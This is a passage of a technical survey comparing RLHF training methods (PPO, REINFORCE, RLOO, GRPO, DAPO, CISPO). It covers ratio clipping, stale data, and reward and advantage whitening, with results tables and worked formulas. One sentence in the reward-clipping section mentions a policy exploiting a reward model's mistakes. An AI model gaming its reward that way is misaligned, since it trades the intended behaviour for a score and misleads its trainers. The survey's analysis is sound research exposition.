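How often clipping acts depends on the training settings, which here kept the policy close to the one that generated the samples. The learning rate was 0.000001, and every method took two gradient steps per batch. In the Llama runs, both the sampling batch and the gradient batch had 2,048 entries, so clipping could not act until the second step. If the 5% figure is an average over both steps, up to 10% of the loss in the second step may have been outside the clipping range. The Pythia runs split each batch of 512 into two halves of 256,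 so they used half of the data before the policy had changed. Huang and colleagues took four steps per batch at three times the learning rate. The result therefore applies to nearly fresh data and provides little evidence about training on staler responses.

Rounding error, by contrast, can make a policy appear to have moved more than it did. *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a Hugging Face blog post on a new implementation of RLOO, reports that the probability ratios differed from 1 even before the first update, because generation and training computed slightly different probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of the data in its PPO runs. Some of the clipping that Ahmadian and colleagues observed may also have come from rounding, in which case their policies moved even less than the 5% suggests.

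### A whole response as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues see little point in treating each token as an action, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and the reward model scores only the complete response. They propose treating the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action, which makes the task a bandit problem.

In this formulation the REINFORCE gradient is

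$$\left(R(x,y) - b\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $R(x,y)$ now stands for the reward model's score minus the KL penalties for the whole response. The baseline $b$ is the average of all the rewards seen so far in training, so there is no critic, and all the tokens of a response share one weight.

A running average ignores how hard each prompt is. If a prompt is so easy that almost any answer scores well, REINFORCE reinforces even a mediocre one. RLOO, which Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects this by sampling $k$ responses to each prompt and using the others as the baseline:

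$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(x,y_j)\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Leaving out response $i$ keeps the baseline independent of the response it applies to, so it reduces noise without adding bias.

| Step | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| PPO to Vanilla PG | λ becomes 1; the ratio and both kinds of clipping go | A learned baseline for each partial response |
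| Vanilla PG to REINFORCE | A running average replaces the learned baseline; each token also bears the KL penalties of earlier tokens | One response per prompt |
| REINFORCE to RLOO | The mean reward of the other responses replaces the running average; the policy writes k responses per prompt | One weight for the whole response |

The four-token response from the earlier GAE example, which earned a reward of 1, shows the effect on each token. Suppose the average reward so far is 0.4 and three other responses to the same prompt earned 1, 0 and 0.

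| Weight on each token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO at λ = 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Vanilla PG | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| REINFORCE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RLOO with four samples | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Treating the response as one action is a smaller change than it sounds. Vanilla PG already gives every token the full final score. The only rewards REINFORCE adds to a token are the KL penalties of earlier tokens, which add some noise but do not change the average gradient. The practical difference is that the baseline no longer varies within a response.

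That variation can be useful. Appending a chosen token is deterministic, but the policy still samples everything that follows, and some partial responses have much higher expected reward than others. A good critic lowers its prediction after a mistake, so the later tokens receive little blame for the bad result. REINFORCE and RLOO give up this help with credit assignment, but the loss may matter very little in responses of about 50 tokens.

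### The win rates

GPT-4 judged each model's responses on 1,000 test prompts against the human-written summary for TL;DR or the response annotators preferred for HH. The table also includes DPO and RAFT, which samples $k$ responses and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward. The lengths are averages for the Llama models on HH.

| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR win rate | HH (Pythia) win rate | HH (Llama) win rate | Length in tokens |
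|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Vanilla PG | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| DPO | – | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

RLOO with four samples beats PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The largest lead is on HH with Llama, where switching from PPO to Vanilla PG accounts for 20.3 of the 32.1 points. Clipping can hardly explain that gain, because removing it at λ = 1 made almost no difference on the same model and dataset. The cause must be either PPO's heavier use of the critic or a problem with the PPO run.

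REINFORCE scores 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher than Vanilla PG. Gains this small may be noise, but they support the claim that short responses don't require a learned baseline, since REINFORCE does at least as well with one fewer model in memory.

RLOO gains a further 5.8 to 8.8 points over REINFORCE, but with four samples per prompt it learns from four times as many responses in the same number of steps. A good part of the gain probably comes from sampling more, since RAFT with four samples also beats REINFORCE on all three tests, even though it only imitates the best response. RLOO does use the samples better than RAFT. Its average win rate is 61.3% against RAFT's 56.1% with two samples per prompt, and 61.9% against 59.5% with four. It also lost less reward than RAFT when the team added random noise to the reward model's scores, presumably because RAFT depends on picking the single best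 response correctly.

### Doubts about the PPO run

PPO's responses on HH averaged 16.5 tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge which response was more helpful, and responses that short will rarely win. For Llama on HH, ranking the methods other than DPO by length gives almost the same order as ranking them by win rate, with only RLOO and RAFT with four samples trading places. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Ahmadian and colleagues did not compare responses of similar length.

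The judge's preference for long answers does not fully explain PPO's weaker results, because PPO also earned less of the reward it was trained on than Vanilla PG, REINFORCE or RLOO. But the PPO run could have been badly tuned, since it raised its own reward poorly and ended in very short answers. The team tried two learning rates for PPO and Vanilla PG, 0.000001 and 0.00001, and three for RLOO and RAFT. Every method ended up using 0.000001, the lowest value in the search, so a lower rate might have suited PPO better. The published training settings give neither λ nor the clipping range for the PPO run, although the team's own experiment showed that λ mattered a great deal.

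PPO also took only two gradient steps per batch, which gave clipping little chance to help. The TL;DR run lasted 600 steps with batches of 512, or at most about 307,000 responses, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on a million.

Huang and colleagues' PPO model of the same size won nearly 80% of its comparisons, but GPT-3.5 was the judge, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 67.6% from Ahmadian and colleagues. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced another algorithm without a critic, nevertheless lists Huang and colleagues' PPO (77.6%) alongside Ahmadian and colleagues' RLOO with four samples (77.9%) for Pythia 6.9B. The two studies' PPO results differ by 10 points, about as much as RLOO's lead over PPO on TL;DR in Ahmadian and colleagues' study.

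*REBEL* reports new PPO runs that support the same conclusion. A 2.8B Pythia model trained with PPO won 67.4% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds. The Cohere team's PPO run had the same win rate with a 6.9B model. Different prompts and reward models may partly explain why the smaller model did as well, but the 6.9B run was probably not close to the best PPO could do.

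### Replications and their limits

Hugging Face, which maintains the TRL training library, repeated the RLOO experiment on TL;DR in June 2024, starting from the SFT and reward models that Huang and colleagues had released. With two samples per prompt, the 6.9B model won 78.7% of its comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. This was 4.5 points above the original result for two samples and slightly above the one for four. A 1B model won 40.1%, up from 21.3% for its SFT model. Hugging Face describes RLOO as competitive with PPO, a more modest claim than a lead of 10 points.

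The replication confirms that RLOO works well, but it is not fully independent, because Ahmadian and colleagues collaborated with Hugging Face on the code. It also does not test the fully stripped-down algorithm, since the new RLOO program still uses PPO's loss, including ratio clipping. That loss has the same gradient as REINFORCE when the new and old policies are identical, as the post shows with a small numerical example.

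Treating the response as one action lets small rounding errors build up, because the ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. Clipping removed the gradient for 20–40% of RLOO's data, compared with about 3% of PPO's. Taking more gradient steps per batch barely changed RLOO's percentage, so Hugging Face attributes the clipping to rounding errors rather than real changes in the policy.

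The post illustrates this with a response whose ratio is 12.2, but the example mistakenly compares old log-probabilities for ten tokens with new ones for only nine. With matching tokens, the ratio is about 0.98. Rounding is still a plausible cause. The token ratios in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of a 53-token response's ratio would have a standard deviation of about 0.37. More than half of responses would then have ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and one-sided clipping would remove the gradient from about 30% of responses. RLOO reached its 78.7% despite this loss of data.

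RLOO needs less computation than PPO, but how much less depends on the number of samples. Hugging Face found that RLOO used 50% to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and trained twice as fast for a 1B model and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. *REBEL* reports less favorable results for RLOO with four samples, using 2.8B models and batches of 512 prompts. Both RLOO and PPO took longer and needed more memory than REBEL's algorithm, which generates two responses per prompt. PPO was slow because it updates two networks, and RLOO because it generates four responses per prompt. A user who can generate only one response per prompt cannot use RLOO but can use REINFORCE. TRL still includes RLOO, and the documentation for Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* cites the Cohere work as its basis.

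*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, November 2025) reports a larger and more independent test from Google Research. It calls the Cohere study eloquent but a "one-off comparison" with a limited search for settings. The researchers compared more than a dozen algorithms in over 3,500 training runs on TL;DR and HH, starting from Gemma 2B, a small open model. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings. The win rates below are against the SFT model, from judges with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Actor-critic is an older method that trains a critic but does not clip the probability ratio.

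| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |

REINFORCE with a baseline beats PPO in every column, by 7 to 12 points. The study did not include RLOO, but it did include GRPO, which also compares responses to the same prompt and beats PPO by 6 to 17 points. These results are the best support for the Cohere team's ranking, because Spangher and colleagues had no part in the original work and searched more widely. The results are still rough, since each win rate comes from 200 prompts and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. Some of the trained models had also collapsed, including one that repeated a fragment of a word until it reached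 the length limit.

Actor-critic and PPO score within two points of each other throughout. That fits the Cohere finding that clipping makes little difference, and it suggests that reliance on a critic limits both methods. The search could have tested this directly by varying λ, but for PPO it varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, and did not vary λ or the clipping range. On HH, the best learning rate it found for PPO was 0.0000001, a tenth of the lowest value that Ahmadian and colleagues tried.

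## Clipping the probability ratio

In the Cohere chat experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it did no harm. In reasoning models, however, several groups have found that clipping changes what the model learns, and some runs without it have collapsed. These models write long solutions before they answer and are trained with verifiable rewards, often with many gradient steps on each batch.

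### When clipping can act

As Zhang, Kim and colleagues show in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the gradient of the clipped objective for one token is

$$\nabla_\theta L_t^{\text{clip}} = m_t \, \rho_t \, \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The mask $m_t$ is 0 if the advantage is positive and $\rho_t > 1+\epsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and $\rho_t < 1-\epsilon$. Otherwise it is 1. The ratio $\rho_t$ therefore helps determine whether a token contributes at all, and it also weights the tokens that do, to correct for the old policy having chosen them instead of the new one.

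Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and the old policy gave a token probability 0.10 while the new policy gives it 0.13, so the ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +1, the objective is min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2. This is constant, so the gradient is zero and PPO stops raising the token's probability. With an advantage of −1, the objective is min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3, which still depends on the policy. The gradient therefore lowers the token's probability, with 1.3 times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

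A token's probability can keep changing after its gradient is clipped to zero, because all tokens share the same network weights. Updates for other tokens can push its ratio further, to 1.4 for example, and clipping will not pull it back. The ratio also scales each token's gradient, which can slow recovery. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) gives the example of a token with a positive advantage whose probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1. The token is not clipped, but its ratio of 1/9 shrinks its gradient, so PPO is slow to restore its probability.

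The clipping mask removes nothing on the first gradient step after sampling, but it can act on later steps even if the program uses each response only once. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and splits the 8,192 responses into 16 gradient batches. The policy is unchanged only for the first batch of 512 responses, and it has taken 15 steps by the time the last batch is used.

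Asynchronous training makes the responses even staler. It runs sampling and training in parallel on separate machines, so the model that generates the responses can be several updates behind the one being trained on them.

Mismatches between sampling and training software, such as the rounding errors in Hugging Face's runs, can also move the ratio away from 1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a severe case in which the sampling and training probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9 and the reward did not grow. Using higher numerical precision in the model's output layer raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked.

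Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software, which took roughly 15% of the computation per step in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The first ratio is then exactly 1 again, but the difference from the real sampling probabilities remains. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a version of PPO with two ratios. One corrects for the difference between the sampler and a recent training policy. The other measures how far the policy has moved since then, and clipping applies only to this second ratio. This fits the view in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) that the mask is mainly meant to limit policy updates. With a single ratio, software error also affects the mask.

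### The clip value in a chat model

Zheng and colleagues found that the clip value made little difference in their chat model, and that clipping did not stabilize training as the KL penalty did.

Clipping could have had some effect under their settings. Each gradient step used 32 of the 128 responses in a batch, so the policy had already changed before it was trained on the last three quarters of the batch. But the learning rate was only 0.0000005, and few ratios may have reached any of the limits.

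Another, more basic reason to expect this result is that ratio clipping measures change from the policy that generated the latest batch, so the limit resets with every batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% on each of ten batches ends up 6.2 times as likely as before without exceeding the limit. The KL penalty measures distance from a fixed model, so it grows as the drift accumulates. The pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues wanted to prevent was this kind of drift.

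*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a chat experiment on Llama 3 8B in which an objective without clipping raised reward more steadily than RLOO with clipping, while response lengths stayed stable. The new objective also made smaller changes to the policy at each update, so the result is evidence for replacing clipping with another restraint rather than training without any.

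### Rare tokens and the upper limit

Clipping the ratio limits the relative change in a token's probability, and it mostly affects rare tokens. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at probability 0.01 gets no further upward push once it passes 0.012. A token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, in effect has no upper limit, because the limit would be greater than 1. For a token that starts at 0.9, for example, it would be 1.08.

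The DAPO team suspected that the upper clipping limit was making its policy's responses less varied. In early runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and some groups of responses to the same prompt became nearly identical. Tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28, a change it called clip-higher, but kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let the probabilities of some tokens fall to zero.

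For a token with probability 0.01, this raises the limit only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds. If the token rose exactly to its limit on every batch, it would reach a probability of 0.5 after 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Clip-higher kept entropy higher and raised accuracy from 36% to 38%, while the full recipe raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. Two points on AIME equal 0.6 of a problem, and the team added its changes in a fixed order with one score for each, so the accuracy gain from clip-higher could easily be noise. The effect on entropy is better supported, because clip-higher was also one of three methods that reduced entropy collapse in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate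 ablation that started from GRPO without a KL penalty or entropy bonus.

MiniMax changed the clipping rule itself. In its early experiments GRPO failed to produce long reasoning, and controlled ablations suggested that clipping was the main cause. Words such as "However", "Wait", "Recheck" and "Aha" often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios tended to be high after one update, and clipping then removed them from later updates. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch and found that raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, was less effective in that setting.

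Its alternative, clipped importance-sampling policy optimization (CISPO), caps the weight and drops the mask. For one token, CISPO maximizes

$$\text{sg}\left[\min\left(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right)\right] \hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where sg means that the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. The general formula also has a lower limit on the weight, but MiniMax did not use it. For the token with ratio 1.3 and advantage +1, a cap of 1.2 gives a weight of 1.2, where PPO gives 0. With advantage −1 the weight is 1.2 instead of PPO's 1.3. CISPO limits how much each token counts in an update but leaves every token in it.

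MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's training dataset with CISPO, GRPO and DAPO. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than the other two after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps. CISPO uses DAPO's length penalty and its rule of dropping prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the effect of the clipping rule better than the comparison with GRPO.

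The cap still mattered when MiniMax extended the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. The later parts of responses degraded into garbled text, and MiniMax's fixes included lowering $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ and tightening gradient clipping.

*LlamaRL* (2025), which uses asynchronous training, provides some further support for capping weights. In its early tests, a cap on one side of the ratio did as well as PPO's clipping or slightly better. Lambert links the timing of such methods to the rise of large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. CISPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips whole responses, both came from companies training these models. Numerical problems make token ratios unstable in them, so PPO's rule may cause less trouble in ordinary models.

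### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards. Because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, the team looked for the cause in the algorithm and attributed the gain to clipping.

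With random rewards, a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the updates cancel on average. With clipping, they no longer do. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before its gradient vanishes, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The updates then favor whatever the model already tends to write. If that usually leads to correct answers, accuracy rises; otherwise, it may fall. If this explanation is right, the effect should vary between models, and base Llama models did get worse in the same study.

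Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings, several times with clipping and several times without. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. The unclipped runs often improved, and some clipped runs declined. A Llama 8B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also improved under random rewards, so the effect is not confined to Qwen models.

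The gains from training without clipping are strong evidence against the claim that clipping is necessary. Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker. They calculate that the raw learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but they compare average absolute sizes, which ignores direction. Under random rewards, the raw signal is mostly noise that cancels over many responses, while even a small correction accumulates if it keeps pushing in the same direction.

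Their own entropy measurements show such an accumulation. Entropy fell steadily in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, although clipping affected only about four tokens in a response of 4,096. The two teams therefore agree that clipping concentrates the policy on outputs it already makes likely, but they disagree about whether this causes the gain in accuracy. The repeated runs support Chen and colleagues.

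### Training without clipping

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio's two roles separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They took two gradient steps per batch and used no KL penalty. When they set the weight $\rho_t$ to 1 and kept the mask, training stayed stable and learning was only marginally worse. Training became unstable within 300 steps when they kept the weight and removed the mask.

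*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) also suggests that the exact size of each token's update matters little. Multiplying DAPO's advantages by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 left peak performance about the same, and so did removing advantage normalization.

Zhang and colleagues then took only one gradient step per batch, which keeps the data fresh and every ratio at 1. The run improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, with the policy far from the reference model, even though none of the data was stale. The run with two steps per batch, where clipping could restrain the second step, did not collapse. Clipping seems to have been slowing the policy's overall movement as well as guarding against stale data. With a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) in place of clipping, the reward still fell to zero around step 900.

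The need for clipping also depends on the size of the updates. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, finished with a reward of 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 in GRPO and 0.875 in Dr. GRPO, so GRPO weights a rare success about three times as heavily.

| Run | Change | Result |
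|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO, two steps per batch | Weight fixed at 1, mask kept | Stable for 300 steps |
| Same | Mask removed, weight kept | Unstable within 300 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO, one step per batch | Clipping present but unable to act | Collapse within 800 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, Dr. GRPO, two steps per batch | Mask removed, weight kept | Stable for 300 steps |
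| Zhang and colleagues, policy gradient with no ratio | Neither weight nor mask | Collapse after 120–180 steps, in both runs |
| Chen and colleagues, distilled Llama 8B, random rewards | No clipping | MATH-500 accuracy up from 65.6% to 76.6%, then a sharp drop near step 150 |

The Llama run shows that short ablations can mislead. A comparison that ended at step 100 would have shown an 11-point gain from removing clipping. Dr. GRPO's 300 steps may also be too few, because Zhang and colleagues' one-step runs looked healthy for a long time too.

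### Stale and asynchronous data

Clipping gives only partial protection as samples get older. In the GRPO experiments of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, a sampled batch up to eight times the size of the gradient batch did not cause collapse by itself, but about eight passes over the same samples made training unstable. Four passes were safe alone but could end in collapse when combined with a larger sampled batch. This pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which GRPO remained stable with 16 gradient steps per batch and each response used once, though its final reward was only 0.66.

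Without clipping, training became unstable at much lower staleness. *MOER* (2026) compares two methods that learn from both their own responses and an expert's. The older method, LUFFY, removes ratio clipping to move further toward the expert's solutions. It showed some late instability with two gradient steps per batch. With four, it collapsed in the middle of training and its entropy exploded. The new method clips the ratio on the policy's own tokens and stayed stable in both settings. It also differs from LUFFY in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping.

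In the hardest published test, no simple limit on the ratio prevented training from collapsing. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with responses that were 12 updates old. It computed the ratio for each token, for the whole response, and as a geometric mean over the response, and for each kind it tried both capping large values and discarding the samples that had them. Results depended heavily on the threshold. The paper was promoting its own method and used one small model, but with six variants tested, the failure is unlikely to be due to one badly chosen rule.

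Discarding responses by the probability ratio of the whole response did especially badly. At both thresholds it could reject nearly every response, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from. Because the token ratios multiply, if each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 20 times as likely, while the geometric mean of the token ratios is only 1.01. In the form that *Regularized Score Centering* describes, the tokens of a rejected response still count in the denominator of the loss, so each rejection shrinks the update.

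### Why a low clipping rate can mislead

An average clipping rate weights all tokens equally, but clipping does not affect them equally. A token is clipped only if its probability has moved unusually far and its advantage would push it further in the same direction. Low-probability tokens meet the first condition much more easily. If a gradient step acted directly on the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, it would shift the log-probability of a sampled token with probability 0.01 at least about 50 times as far as that of one with probability 0.9.

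Clipping only 0.1% of tokens can therefore have a large effect. That is enough to clip every instance of a word that occurs once in a thousand tokens, and if that word is "Wait", the policy may stop learning to check its work.

The clipped tokens would also have contributed more than their share to the gradient. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and measured the part of the gradient that clipping removed. Both this part and the remaining gradient grew during training, and updates became less stable late in training. Counting clipped tokens would not reveal this growth, which may be more a symptom of stale data than a cause of instability.

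Because the selection is systematic, more data does not average out the loss. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting bias by a term proportional to $\kappa(1 + 1/\epsilon)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the old and new policies. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.28 on both sides would cut $(1 + 1/\epsilon)^2$ from 36 to about 21, though the wider range may also let $\kappa$ grow. The bound is worst-case and relies on strong assumptions.

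Zhang and colleagues tested selection directly with their own rule, which discards any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. The rule discarded 24.7% of all tokens, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clipping, and training remained stable even with one step per batch. When they discarded the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps.

They explain this by how much a small change disturbs the whole distribution. Moving a token's probability from $p$ to $p + \delta$ costs a KL divergence of at least about

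$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Changing a token's probability by 0.01 produces a KL divergence of 0.0002 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.005 at $p = 0.99$, which is 25 times as large. The formula is symmetric around $p = 0.5$, so the divergence is equally large at $p = 0.01$. The rare tokens that MiniMax wanted to keep in the update are therefore among those that can disturb the policy most.

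## Whitening and clipping rewards, advantages and values

Ratio clipping acts on the last step of a PPO update, after the advantages are computed. Several other operations rescale or limit the numbers computed before that step. Researchers often call all of these operations normalization, although they act on different quantities and average over different sets of samples.

| Operation | What it does | Samples behind the mean and standard deviation |
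|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by a standard deviation | Running history of the training run |
| Reward whitening | Subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation; some programs add the mean back | Running history in PPO-max, minibatch in the summarization study |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards beyond a fixed limit | None |
| Advantage whitening | Subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation | Minibatch in many PPO programs, whole batch in REINFORCE++, responses to one prompt in GRPO |
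| Value clipping | Limits how far the critic's prediction moves in one round of updates | None; the limit surrounds the old prediction for the same token |

### Effects on the gradient

Reward scaling divides every reward by the same number. This changes the size of the policy gradient but not its direction, and AdamW, a common optimizer, largely cancels the change because it divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Scaling can still change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the scores. If a program divides the scores by 1.9 and then subtracts a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, the policy trains as if the coefficient were 0.095 with the original scores.

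Reward whitening also subtracts a mean. Subtracting it once per response changes little, because the critic soon learns to predict the lower rewards. Subtracting it from every token's reward makes the total reward depend on the response's length. The samples used to compute the mean and standard deviation also matter. If they come from a running history, a score of 2 gives almost the same reward in one batch as in the next. If they come from the current minibatch and the standard deviation is 1, a score of 2 gives a reward of +1 when the minibatch mean is 1 and −1 when it is 3. The critic can't predict that difference from the text, so its training becomes noisier.

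Reward clipping gives all responses beyond a limit the same reward, so the gradient no longer favors the best of them. If scores are normally distributed and the limits are 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean, about 76% of responses are clipped, and the reward becomes close to a good-or-bad label. A policy that exploits the reward model's mistakes then gains no more from an extreme score than from a moderately good one.

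Advantage whitening happens after the critic makes its predictions. Dividing by one standard deviation for all the responses in an update changes only the size of the gradient, but dividing by a separate one for each prompt changes the direction of the overall gradient, because it changes how much the prompts count relative to each other. Value clipping changes only the critic's gradient, and it affects the policy through the advantages in later batches.

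### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose a batch consists of two prompts, and the model writes eight responses to each. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model gets four right on the easy prompt and one right on the hard prompt.

| Advantage | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean subtracted, no division | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
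| Group mean, group standard deviation | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 1.18 | −1.18 | 2.06 | −0.29 |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | 1.48 | −0.67 | 1.48 | −0.67 |

The sum of the absolute advantages roughly measures each prompt's weight in the update. Without dividing by a standard deviation, the sum is 4 for the easy prompt and 1.75 for the hard one, so the hard prompt has 44% of the easy prompt's weight. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales both sums equally, so the ratio stays at 44%. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation, as GRPO does, raises the ratio to 66%, because the standard deviation is 0.33 on the hard prompt and 0.5 on the easy one.

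Subtracting the batch mean gives a success on the hard prompt no larger an advantage than a success on the easy one. The advantages sum to +3.2 for the easy prompt and −3.2 for the hard one, so this update favors whatever the model wrote for the easy prompt and discourages what it wrote for the hard one. These shifts cancel over many batches, but they add noise.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes the three methods as different uses of σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of responses to one prompt. GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where σ is zero. For $G$ responses with right-or-wrong rewards, the absolute advantages sum to $2G\sigma^2$ without the division and $2G\sigma$ with it. In all three methods, an evenly split group has the most weight and a group with only right or only wrong answers has none. GRPO's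 division narrows the gap in weight between prompts but does not reverse it.

### Steadier training in a chat model

Engstrom and colleagues found that reward scaling was one of the additions PPO needed to reach the highest rewards in robot control. Zheng and colleagues tried it when training their chat model, dividing each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, and saw similar training curves with and without it. The size of the rewards may explain the difference. A robot's total reward can grow into the thousands during training, and the critic's predictions have to grow with it, whereas a reward model's scores usually stay within a few points of each other.

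Whitening the rewards and then clipping them kept training stable for as long as the runs lasted. Early in training, the curves looked similar at every clipping limit. Later, runs with looser limits moved further from the starting policy and reached higher rewards, though Zheng and colleagues warn that higher rewards do not mean better responses. Even with a tight limit of 0.3, the training metrics kept rising, which they took as a sign that a longer run would also collapse. Clipping may therefore have slowed the drift without stopping it. They recommend a loose limit combined with other restraints on the policy.

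Whitening advantages and clipping them tightly had a similar effect to clipping rewards, but a good limit was harder to find, so the team preferred to constrain the rewards.

Changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the critic's loss when the team combined them. Two combinations converged: reward scaling with value clipping, and whitening and clipping applied only to rewards and advantages. The team did not explain the conflict, but the order of the steps suggests a possible cause. Value clipping slows the critic, so its errors stay in the advantages for longer. Advantage whitening then rescales the advantages to unit variance, even if they consist mostly of those errors.

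Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing these modifications, yet PPO-max whitens and clips rewards and also clips values, which matches neither of the two combinations. PPO-max was still stable, perhaps because it uses a KL penalty or trains the critic separately at the start.

### Reward whitening and summary length

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, training their summarization models with and without reward whitening while keeping advantage whitening in both versions. The models trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so reward whitening seems to have affected the summaries' length more than their quality.

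The formula they used may explain the shorter summaries. It whitens the reward of every token, including the KL penalties, and then adds the mean back. Leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new reward is

$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

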